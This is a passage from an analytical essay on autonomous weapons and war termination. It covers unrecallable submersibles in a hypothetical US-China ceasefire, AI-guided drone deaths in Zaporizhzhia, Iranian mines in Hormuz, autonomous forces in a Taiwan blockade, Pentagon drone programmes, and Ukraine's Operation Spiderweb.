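Leys expects the same pressure in a war between major powers, where each side could attack the other's satellites, computer networks and undersea cables. Even if the links survived, a large fleet of uncrewed vehicles could send more messages than the radio channels or the operators could handle. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has therefore funded a project in which a group of drones would find, identify and attack targets with one operator or none.

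According to CSIS, the small Russian V2U attack drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no communications equipment. Russia could not cancel an attack by these later drones after launch, and Ukraine had no signal to jam.

A designer could keep a receiver just for a recall order and let the weapon continue its mission if no order arrives. But an enemy who was already jamming would block the order, and an enemy who learned the code could recall the weapons. The receiver is therefore least dependable in the conditions that led the military to choose an autonomous weapon.

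### A ceasefire that the submersibles never heard of

One of Leys's five scenarios describes this problem in a war between the United States and China. It starts when an autonomous American aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that might have shown why it happened.

In the next few days, each side destroys many of the other's communications satellites and command posts in the Pacific. Before losing its own, the United States orders a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to patrol the South China Sea and sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Two weeks later the UN brokers a ceasefire so that the two governments can negotiate an armistice. During the talks, a submersible that has received no word of the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials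 have to admit that they cannot call off the submersibles until they have rebuilt their satellite network, and China breaks off the talks.

The talks fail even though the submersible has not malfunctioned and Washington wants the ceasefire to hold, because Washington cannot give the assurance that Schelling thought coercion needed. A threat gives the other side a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. Suppose that China expects to lose ten more ships if it fights on and none if it stops, and that it values the concessions Washington demands at seven ships. Accepting leaves China three ships better off. But if the submersibles would sink four ships even after a ceasefire, stopping saves only six, and China does better to keep fighting even though the American threat is as strong as before.

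A government might deliberately give up the power to recall a weapon to strengthen a threat. In Leys's Korean scenario, the United States would have to program the robotic sentries to cut all communication once an invasion triggered them, or Seoul would not trust them to strike automatically. This programming would give North Korea more reason not to invade, but less reason to stop an invasion once it had begun. A software fault or a large military exercise might also set off the sentries.

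People out of contact can also fight on after a war. Leys compares the submersibles to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on Pacific islands after 1945, and argues that Japan could still promise peace because these men were essentially harmless. Though harmless to the United States, they endangered the islanders. Hiroo Onoda, the best known of them, belonged to a small group that reportedly killed about 30 people in the Philippines. He ignored leaflets announcing the surrender and gave up in 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. A submersible would be harder to reach this way because it would respond only to the signals its designers had provided for.

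Leys's scenario leaves out very low frequency radio, which navies already use to send orders to submerged submarines from large transmitters on land that don't depend on satellites. For the submersibles to be out of reach, China would have to destroy these transmitters too, including any outside the Pacific, or the submersibles would have to lack the long aerial needed to receive the signals. A navy might leave the aerial off a small submersible to save space and avoid detection.

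Washington could also have told China about the submersibles when the ceasefire began, so that Chinese ships could avoid them. But that would have revealed roughly where its best hidden weapons were to an enemy it might soon be fighting again. Admitting the problem only after the sinking would be worse, because China could not tell whether Washington had really lost contact with the submersibles or was using that as an excuse to keep attacking.

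### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented deaths from a drone that apparently chose its own target occurred during the war in Ukraine on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the south-eastern city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

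The fullest account is Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once the drone was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get round a building on the way, hit a wall and exploded.

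Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, lists several reasons investigators had to think that nobody was flying the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of objects it would attack.

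Nearly all of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but those photographs show two other drones that had failed to explode. A missing antenna proves only that no one was controlling the drone by radio, and a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends on the computer and its code.

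If the account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon with narrow limits, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there. The deaths seem to have come from poor steering, because the drone never reached the tanks. A pilot watching the video might have hit the same wall, but could also have seen people running and turned away. Moffett, who has written a book on military AI, thinks in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that treating all fuel containers as targets is probably a war crime, which would make the people who set the target list responsible even if the drone had flown perfectly.

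### How far autonomous targeting has spread

Both sides in Ukraine routinely use AI in the last stage of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. The Molniya-2, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, can follow a target that its operator has locked on to and continue the attack if the radio link fails. Its software follows a moving shape that contrasts with the background, but cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. According to CSIS, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of these drones in September 2025. CSIS also reports that onboard software in Ukrainian drones can recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, and from up to two kilometres in good conditions.

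Software that picks the target itself is much less common. Ukraine says Russia has been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. CSIS thinks Russia had probably used it in combat earlier, in the V2U drone. It describes an incident from May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked together. But V2Us intercepted a few weeks later still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from V2Us, although one of its own researchers, Kateryna Bondar, told the New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first documented ones.

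Ukraine has tested similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select their own targets. According to Meduza, no one has reported deaths from these systems. An earlier test may have killed soldiers. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, says that in 2024 quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode. He said that nobody could contact them or see their video, and that "everything it sees will be killed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, 2026).

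Piloted drones found a couple of dead Russian soldiers after a test of fully autonomous drones, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The same article quotes a Ukrainian commander who says his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the important decisions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test, near the town of Chasiv Yar, as unconfirmed. The claim comes from a drone manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in it.

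No ceasefire in this war is known to have failed because of a weapon that its owner could not reach, but there has been little opportunity for that to happen. Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports that talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 produced a large prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire. The war supports the first half of Leys's argument, that cut communications push armies towards autonomy, but hasn't yet tested the second half.

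### Sea mines and the Strait of Hormuz

Sea mines have posed the same problem for more than a century. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, and the navy that laid it usually cannot switch it off remotely. Altmann and Sauer would call most mines automatic rather than autonomous, but the distinction matters little when a government wants to stop its weapons.

In 1907, after drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had sunk merchant ships, governments agreed rules on mines in the eighth Hague Convention. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour of its owner losing control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. Countries must also warn shipping about mined areas when military needs allow, and do their utmost to remove their mines when the war ends. The convention doesn't limit how long an anchored mine may stay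 active. Its technical rules for mines cover only those that explode on contact, so they don't apply to CAPTOR, which detects ships by sound.

Iran's mines in the Strait of Hormuz are the nearest real case to Leys's submersibles. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iranian crews in small, fast boats apparently laid mines in the dark without mapping them, and some drifted. President Trump made the "complete, immediate, and safe" reopening of the strait the main condition of a ceasefire in April. Iran could not meet that condition quickly even if it wanted to, because it had lost track of its mines. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* argues that this helps explain why the talks in Islamabad struggled. Euronews (2026) reported that neither government knew how many mines remained or where they were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran's deputy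 foreign minister denied that Iran was laying any.

The mines were still keeping ships away in late June, after the two governments had signed a memorandum that called for Iran to begin clearing them within 30 days. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) reports that about 25 ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with 125 before the war. Estimates then put the number of mines at about 80. In August US officials said that only 11 of more than 200 suspicious objects had turned out to be mines, according to an Axios report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz* (2026). Stephen's *US cleared Hormuz mines. Iran may have found a new way* (2026) reports that American forces had cleared the main lanes by September.

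The comparison with Leys's scenario has limits. The mines made the talks harder but did not end them, and the two sides also disagreed over Iran's plan to charge ships a toll and an American blockade of Iranian ports. The mines also had some value to Iran. *Minefields, stalled talks keep Strait of Hormuz in strategic limbo* (Hussain, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Iran's grip on shipping remained "real" and "strong" after the fighting stopped, though Iran could keep frightening ships away more easily than it could offer to stop.

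Chatham House suggests that Iran could have used mine clearance as an assurance by sharing what it knew about the mines' locations, types and arming settings. A government that has lost contact with its submersibles could similarly share their patrol areas, but only if it had recorded those areas and the submersibles had stayed within them.

### Limits set before launch

If a government may be unable to recall a weapon, it can decide before launch when the weapon will stop. The danger after a ceasefire lasts until the weapon runs out of power, reaches a limit or hears a recall order, whichever comes first:

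*days of danger = earliest day on which the weapon stops − day of the ceasefire*

If the result is negative, there is no danger. Suppose a submersible leaves port on day 0 with power for 90 days. It loses contact on day 3, the ceasefire starts on day 14 and contact returns on day 60. The ceasefire after two weeks comes from Leys's scenario, and the other dates are invented.

| Setting | Stops attacking on | Days of danger after the ceasefire | Days of fighting lost before it |
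|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | day 60, when the recall order arrives | 46 | 0 |
| Time limit of 21 days | day 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Time limit of 10 days | day 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Return to port after 5 days without contact | day 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Disarm within an hour of losing contact, as for drifting mines | day 3 | 0 | 11 |

A perfect limit would stop the submersible on day 14, but nobody can know that when it leaves port. A navy that chooses a short limit has to keep sending replacements, which is easier if the weapons are cheap and the base is near. If contact had returned on day 10, the ceasefire order would have got through at once and none of the limits would have been needed.

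Limits that depend on losing contact are the safest in the table, but an enemy can exploit them. China could disarm every submersible by jamming it, or send the whole force home by keeping up the jamming for five days. It could not make a fixed time limit expire early. A rule to return to port also wouldn't work for one-way attack drones, which are not built to travel back. On its way home, a submersible might pass Chinese ships whose captains couldn't know that it had stopped attacking.

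A geographic limit might have saved the cruiser. The submersibles had orders to patrol the South China Sea, but the sinking took place to the west, in the Strait of Malacca. Leys doesn't explain how the submersible got there. A weapon can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its position, and a submerged vehicle cannot receive satellite navigation signals. If its position estimate drifted by a kilometre a day, it could be wrong by 14 km after two weeks. That error matters little in the open sea, but it is more than a third of the width of the Strait of Hormuz at its narrowest. A geographic limit also doesn't protect enemy ships that are inside the permitted area when the ceasefire starts.

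A limit reassures the other side only if that side believes in it. China could not inspect the submersible's software, and the United States would have a reason to lie about it. A small battery is more convincing than a timer, because an enemy who captures one submersible can work out how long the others will last. If both sides knew the date when the submersibles would stop, negotiators could also allow for attacks that come after a peace agreement, as older treaties did when news traveled slowly. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States required the return of ships captured more than 12 days after ratification off the North American coast, or more than 120 days after it in the most distant seas. Time and area limits have also come up in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

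Supporters of autonomous drones can reply that most of them don't fly long enough to need recalling. The quadcopters in the 2024 Ukrainian test flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes, according to WireByte's *AI-controlled drones kill soldiers in Ukraine test* (2026). The longest-range V2U can travel a little over 100 km, which takes about an hour at an assumed speed of 100 km/h. A V2U launched just before a ceasefire can therefore endanger it for only about an hour, however long the communications outage lasts. Commanders could remove that risk by stopping launches an hour before the ceasefire.

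This reply is convincing for the drones that Russia and Ukraine are known to have tested. It doesn't cover a strike that a government regrets minutes after launch, and it holds only if headquarters can still reach the crews who launch the drones. A drone that can wait on the ground can also remain a threat for much longer than its flight time. For its June 2025 raid on Russian bombers, Ukraine hid short-range drones in lorries that carried them to the airfields. An autonomous drone that could lie switched off beside a road for a month before attacking would need a time limit as much as a submersible does, even if it could fly for only ten minutes.

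## A blockade of Taiwan, and whether a force of autonomous weapons offers a measured answer

A time limit can make an autonomous weapon stop on a chosen day, but a government also has to control how much force the weapon uses before then. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would make this difficult, because China could keep each move too small to justify a war, and the United States would need to respond on roughly the same scale for weeks or months.

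A blockade closes a coast to shipping, and international law treats it as an act of war. A quarantine restricts shipping in much the same way but is presented as law enforcement. President Kennedy used the word "quarantine" in 1962, when he ordered the US Navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, published in February 2025, predicts that Beijing would also avoid the word "blockade" and would announce stricter customs inspections instead. Chinese coast guard ships would wait near Taiwan's main ports, board cargo ships, search them and question their crews. The maritime militia, fishing crews who take orders from the military, would crowd the same waters. The Chinese navy would stay further out, mainly to warn off other countries.

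China could raise or lower the pressure in small steps. It could stop every ship or only those from certain countries, hold them for hours or days, and let food through but not weapons. Even if most cargo arrived, shipping companies that obeyed the inspectors would be supporting China's claim to rule the island. Chinese forces practised taking up these positions in October 2024, in an exercise with 153 aircraft and 43 ships.

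### From escort to sinking

The United States could escort merchant ships into Taiwanese ports, or impose a counter-blockade by stopping ships bound for China. To stop a merchant ship, a navy usually warns it, then fires to disable it, and sinks it only as a last resort. Uncrewed craft can help with all of these steps, but to very different degrees.

| Step | What uncrewed craft could do | What needs a crew on the spot |
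|---|---|---|
| Escort | Sail alongside, look for mines, film anyone who interferes | Putting American lives at stake, which makes it riskier for China to attack the convoy |
| Inspection | Find, follow and photograph a ship | Boarding it, reading its papers and searching its cargo |
| Warning | Broadcast an order to stop, or fire ahead of the ship | Going aboard if the ship stays silent, to learn whether its captain is defiant or its radio is broken |
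| Disabling fire | Hit the rudder or engine, most reliably if a remote operator aims | Helping the injured and taking the drifting ship in tow |
| Sinking | Attack with a mine, a torpedo or an explosive drone | Rescuing survivors |

Autonomous weapons are much better at sinking ships than at inspecting them. Many of the cheap ones are flying or floating bombs, which cannot fire a warning shot and wait for a response. A state that lays mines can announce where they are and let each captain decide whether to enter the area, but it cannot adjust the damage they do. Mines outside Taiwan's ports would also deter the merchant ships that the United States wanted to keep coming.

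Better sensors would solve only part of this problem. The American company General Dynamics is developing Hammerhead, a mine that analyses the signatures of passing ships and launches a homing torpedo at those it classifies as hostile. It might be trained to distinguish a Chinese coast guard ship from a freighter, but a proportionate response depends on whether the coast guard ship is seizing the freighter or just passing it, which the mine could not determine.

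### Why Washington might hold autonomous weapons back

The Belfer Center doubts that the United States should use autonomous weapons in a blockade, and its doubts are more persuasive because it wants the country to buy them to defeat an invasion. It gives three reasons to expect a president to refuse permission. Fully autonomous weapons would do nothing in surveillance, escort or counter-blockade that crewed or remotely piloted craft couldn't do. Programmers would struggle to make them neither too aggressive nor too passive. And when each side is trying to make the other back down without a war, leaders will want to decide for themselves whether China has crossed a red line.

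An automatic tripwire like the one Sacks imagined would not solve this. The Belfer Center thinks Washington would struggle to prove that it had told software to attack anything crossing a line, so China might test the line gradually. If China sent a single fishing boat across, the software could sink it, which would be excessive, or ignore it and show that the line would not be enforced. A coast guard captain could instead block the boat's path or turn a water cannon on it.

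A blockade also lasts long enough for rare mistakes to become likely. To take invented figures, if 200 civilian vessels pass an armed patrol each day for 60 days, the software must make 12,000 correct decisions. At an error rate of one in 10,000, there is about a 70 per cent chance that it will attack at least one innocent vessel. Such an attack could start a war if it happened during a quarantine, but would change little during an invasion, when most merchant ships would have left the area and other ships were already being sunk.

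The argument has a gap, because the Belfer Center also suggests that leaders might use "advanced smart mines" in a blockade. Under the Pentagon's definition, a mine that picks its own target is an autonomous weapon regardless of what craft laid it, and it raises the same problems of judgement and recall. There is also some reason to doubt that officials would be so careful, since the expert teams in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame hardly distinguished between a reliable AI weapon and an unreliable one.

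Chinese defences would narrow the choice further. According to the Belfer Center, drones became less effective in Ukraine from late summer 2024 as jamming and false satellite-navigation signals improved. Russia's mass drone attacks on Ukraine and Iran's on Israel achieved little by themselves against strong air defences. China has jammers, anti-aircraft guns and microwave weapons that can destroy small drones. This evidence dates from 2024, and onboard software has since made many drones harder to jam, but it doesn't protect them from guns or microwaves.

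China would probably jam communications throughout a blockade. That would cut off remotely piloted boats and leave only autonomous ones, which leaders would be reluctant to release. A crewed warship might then be the only armed vessel nearby that could still operate and had people aboard to exercise judgement.

If leaders do hold autonomous weapons back during a blockade, the weapons will be of little use, though they will not cause an excessive response. Whether owning them limits the government then depends on how many crewed ships, boarding teams and remotely piloted craft it still has.

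### The Aquatic Tiger wargame

In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a two-day game that included underwater drones in a crisis of this kind. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes the game, which was played by former officials, scholars and industry experts. One team played the United States, another played China, and a third ran the game and judged the results. The American team had AI-controlled submersibles that had a range of more than 1,000 km, could carry sensors or an explosive charge, and were small enough to launch from the back of a truck. Albacore, a company that develops underwater drones, funded the game and gave technical advice, but its staff did not help write the report.

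China opened with a quarantine, ordering all air and sea cargo for Taiwan to pass through mainland ports for inspection. The American team sent drones and other forces to watch the area and show resolve. The drones got into position, but China did not change its plans. The drones were poor signals of resolve because they were designed to stay hidden, and other sensors took better pictures for the public.

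Then a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel, and soon afterwards the frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The report doesn't say who was responsible. China's players assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and attacked bases on Taiwan. The United States had been operating some of its drones deniably, and contractors and research groups had been running others. This was meant to lower the risk of escalation, but it would also make it hard for the United States to prove that none of these drones had sunk the frigate.

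In the final turn, the two countries fought over access to the island. Drones swarmed and sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan. In the Taiwan Strait, which is narrow and shallow, China destroyed the drones faster than replacements could arrive. As a hypothetical example (no such figures were published for the game), if 20 drones a day reached the strait and China destroyed a fifth of those present each day, the number there would level off at about 100. Garlauskas therefore suggests launching drones directly from Taiwan's west coast. The fighting was still growing when the game ended.

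Drew Holliday, who led the Chinese team, concluded that the drones might shape China's operations but would not deter them, because the decision to use force would be political. Still, the game gave some support to the view that uncrewed weapons add options. At the northern end of the Taiwan Strait, the American team was unwilling to risk its few attack submarines, so without the drones it would have had little to send. China's players destroyed drones without much hesitation, as states often do when nobody is aboard.

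After the game, participants discussed having drones follow Chinese merchant ships, reveal themselves selectively as a threat, and disable or sink the ships if that failed. This would be closer to a graduated response than anything the drones did in the game. But a small drone's mast stands only about a metre above the water, where waves of one to two metres are common, so it would have trouble identifying a ship more than a few nautical miles away. The players did not explore who would authorise each attack, or how an order would reach a submerged drone. The game is better evidence about whether the drones survive and whether they are noticed than about whether a government could use them proportionately.

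### What the United States has bought and organised

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, the main American effort to buy such craft in large numbers. It was to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger forces. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years, according to *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024).

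Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline in August 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) quotes a former director of the programme as saying that thousands more were on contract. Responsible Statecraft, summarising reports in the Wall Street Journal, describes systems that were unreliable, too expensive to buy in quantity or little more than ideas when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones together.

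Some of the weapons that Replicator bought are not autonomous, such as the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb that attacks targets an operator has programmed in advance. A version of the Altius-600 drone can identify and strike targets independently, according to the Belfer Center, but the Pentagon has not disclosed how much autonomy the systems it bought have. The Belfer Center estimated in 2025 that fully autonomous weapons with the range and intelligence to defend Taiwan were at least five years away.

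In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group received $226 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026), all but $1 billion of the request depends on a separate budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority but by September looked increasingly likely to fail.

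On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the weapons cost. Responding to a blockade would require different skills, such as judging when not to fire.

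### What the money might displace

A government could have fewer choices in a blockade if it paid for autonomous weapons by giving up ships, crews or missiles it would need. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, raised this possibility in June 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* quotes him saying that if the reconciliation bill fails, the department could make trade-offs "against exquisite weapons and systems", meaning its most advanced and expensive ones.

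Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, has contrasted a $100,000 drone with the $2 billion warship it might attack. Keeping even a tenth of the $53.6 billion in doubt would cost as much as two or three such warships. A fleet with fewer escorts could protect fewer convoys, but warships take years to build, so cuts in 2027 would mostly affect crises in the 2030s.

There is little sign yet that this has happened. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the Pentagon's total request at $1.5 trillion, and the DAWG request is less than 4 per cent of that. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than requested for a list of priorities that includes shipbuilding and munitions as well as drones. An article from the Hoover Institution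 proposes taking $40 billion for uncrewed weapons from spending on service contractors, without cutting the fleet.

People may be harder to find than money. Each service is to create career fields for robotics. If a service fills them with sailors who would otherwise serve on escorts or in boarding teams, it will lose skills that no drone can replace. But if uncrewed boats take over routine patrols, they could free sailors for escort and boarding work.

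### One fault in every copy

A government could also lose many weapons at once because they share the same software, navigation method or suppliers. An average failure rate does not show this risk. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, between 870 and 930 will almost always work. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that a single fault disables all of them, the average number that work is still 900, but the government could be left with no working drones.

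Buying several designs reduces the risk of losing every drone but increases the risk of losing at least a quarter of them. If a government buys 250 drones of each of four designs, and each design has a separate 10 per cent chance of a fatal fault, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one fails is about one in three. This assumes that the designs have nothing important in common. Replicator also bought software to let different drones work together, and a fault in shared software could affect all of them.

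The Pentagon's plans could make its weapons either more uniform or more varied. Marks heard from special forces troops who were using six to eight systems in one exercise, and wants to "pick one or two" and make them standard, because each system requires different skills. Standardizing would make training easier, but it would also make a shared failure worse. Another general, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), said that most of the money would go toward developing new capabilities rather than buying large lots of one thing.

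Jamming in Ukraine has already caused this kind of failure in guided weapons. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite signals. Once Russian forces learned to jam those signals, its accuracy fell so far that Ukraine largely stopped using it, even though no individual shell was defective. The autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia avoided this weakness by comparing the ground with stored images, but many drones running the same recognition software could all mistake the same decoy for a target.

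Another weakness the weapons share is their supply of parts. A member of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said at a hearing in March that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones, and that US forces cannot buy the cheaper drones because their software or supply chains might have vulnerabilities. Even an American-made drone may contain Chinese batteries, motors or magnets, and China could stop exporting these parts on the day it announced its customs inspections.

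Crewed forces can also fail together. In October 2018 the United States briefly grounded its entire fleet of F-35 fighters to check a fuel tube. A shared fault limits a government's choices most when the government has no other forces to use, so the danger is greater if drones replace other forces than if they only supplement them.

### Cheap weapons as a deterrent

Supporters of these weapons hope to prevent the crisis. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month, which "buys me the time for the rest of everything". If that worked, uncrewed weapons would give Washington more time to decide, because it would not have to choose between a hasty counter-attack and losing the island.

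The shortage of other weapons strengthens the case for autonomous weapons. Wargames cited by the Belfer Center suggest that in a war over Taiwan the United States could lose dozens of ships and use up its long-range munitions within the first week. One of these, an anti-ship missile, costs $3 million and takes two years to build. Thirty drones at $100,000 each would cost the same, though each would carry a much smaller warhead.

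Cheap weapons have helped to break a blockade. When Russia threatened ships bound for Ukrainian ports in 2023, Ukraine used missiles and explosive boats, most of them remotely piloted, to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, and grain ships began to sail again. But Ukraine was already at war, so sinking a Russian warship crossed no new threshold. It would be a major escalation for an American drone to sink a Chinese coast guard ship during customs inspections.

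If autonomous weapons deter an invasion, China might also choose a quarantine instead, and the weapons are much less useful against that. But a quarantine frightens Taiwan partly because an invasion could follow. If China could no longer invade with much hope of success, Taiwan and its allies could hold out longer and respond more mildly.

Taiwan could also operate the weapons itself. Holliday expects China would treat attacks by Taiwanese drones as part of a domestic conflict and might avoid striking American forces in return. Supplying drones to Taiwan would therefore give the United States an option between doing nothing and fighting China directly, although Taiwan would decide when to use them.

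### What China is building

Much less is public about Chinese autonomous weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. The researchers found that China was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The requests don't show which of these systems the military already has or how well they work.

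The researchers suggest that Chinese leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own officers. More than half of the most senior officers have lost their posts since an anti-corruption campaign began in 2022. A leader who trusts software more than generals may be more willing to delegate to it. That would weaken Horowitz's argument that officers limit delegation because they want to control their weapons.

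The Belfer Center warns that an arms race in these weapons could favour China, because it has more factories, lower costs and a large commercial drone industry. If so, an American advantage in large numbers of cheap drones might not last. However, more drones would not make it much easier for China to run a quarantine, because it would still need inspectors to board ships and question crews. If it replaced the inspectors with armed drones, it would find it harder to claim that it was only enforcing customs rules.

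## Drones against nuclear forces: Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bombers

The American team in the Aquatic Tiger wargame used its small submersibles against Chinese warships, but a Chinese admiral might worry that such craft could also follow the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. By raising such fears, a state's own conventional weapons could indirectly leave it less time to respond to a threat. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of essays that includes Horowitz's 2026 article, expects that a government that fears for its nuclear forces may adopt launch on warning, put more weight on striking first, or delegate the authority to fire in advance.

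Suppose a state keeps its nuclear missiles on lorries in a forest and expects most of them to survive an attack. If a rival merely buys conventional drones that seem able to find the lorries, the state's leaders may no longer dare to wait until an attack is over before responding. In the earlier example of a warhead that arrives in 30 minutes, they would have 13 minutes to decide. The rival loses time too, because it now faces a government that might launch on a false alarm, and its own leaders must be ready to respond within minutes.

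Drones can be destabilizing even if they don't work, as long as an adversary believes they do. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper based on three workshops, Geist and Lohn (2018) argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

### How Operation Spiderweb worked

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack Russia's long-range bombers at their airfields. Its security service, the SSU, had prepared the operation for 18 months. According to the SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, its agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, bought five lorries and hired drivers. They smuggled in 150 drones and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged. Each drone carried 1.6 kg of explosive, designed to burn through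 an aircraft's skin and blow up inside. The agents left Russia before the drivers set off for the airfields.

The SSU then opened the roofs by remote control, and 117 drones flew at four bases, two of them more than 1,600 km from Ukraine. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, reports that an attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka in Russia's far east, failed because munitions exploded on the way. That may explain why 33 of the 150 drones never took part.

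Human operators seem to have flown most of the drones. SSU head Vasyl Malyuk told Interfax-Ukraine that he had given each operator a specific aircraft to hit and a model of the terrain around it. Janes infers from the control footage that the drones sent data over Russian mobile networks and flew part of the way on autopilot, and that operators took manual control near the target.

Accounts differ on what the software did when a link failed. The SSU reported that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically on reaching a specific target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* describes drones that found targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. A drone was an autonomous weapon, at least for the last few seconds, if it searched the airfield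 for a bomber rather than only following a route to one its operator had chosen. Ukraine has not published how many drones lost their signal, so the raid is better evidence about cheap uncrewed weapons than about autonomous ones. A similar raid now might depend more on onboard software, since Russia often shuts down mobile internet when it expects drones.

### What Russia lost

Ukraine first said it had hit 41 aircraft, and the SSU's *June 1, 2025* later described all 41 as destroyed. Independent counts are much lower. Janes compared videos of the attack with satellite images and concluded that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. It also found two aircraft that were damaged and eight that were possibly damaged. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same 12 as the likely losses.

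American officials thought Ukraine had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gave the highest independent figures, with 15 aircraft shown destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases.

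Janes lists seven Tu-95s among the destroyed aircraft, and only these counted as strategic bombers under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. They were about a tenth of Russia's strategic bombers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia still has 595 launchers for strategic weapons: 60 bombers, 208 missiles on submarines and 327 on land. Seven aircraft equal little more than 1 per cent of that total. Russia also normally stores its bombers' nuclear weapons separately from the aircraft.

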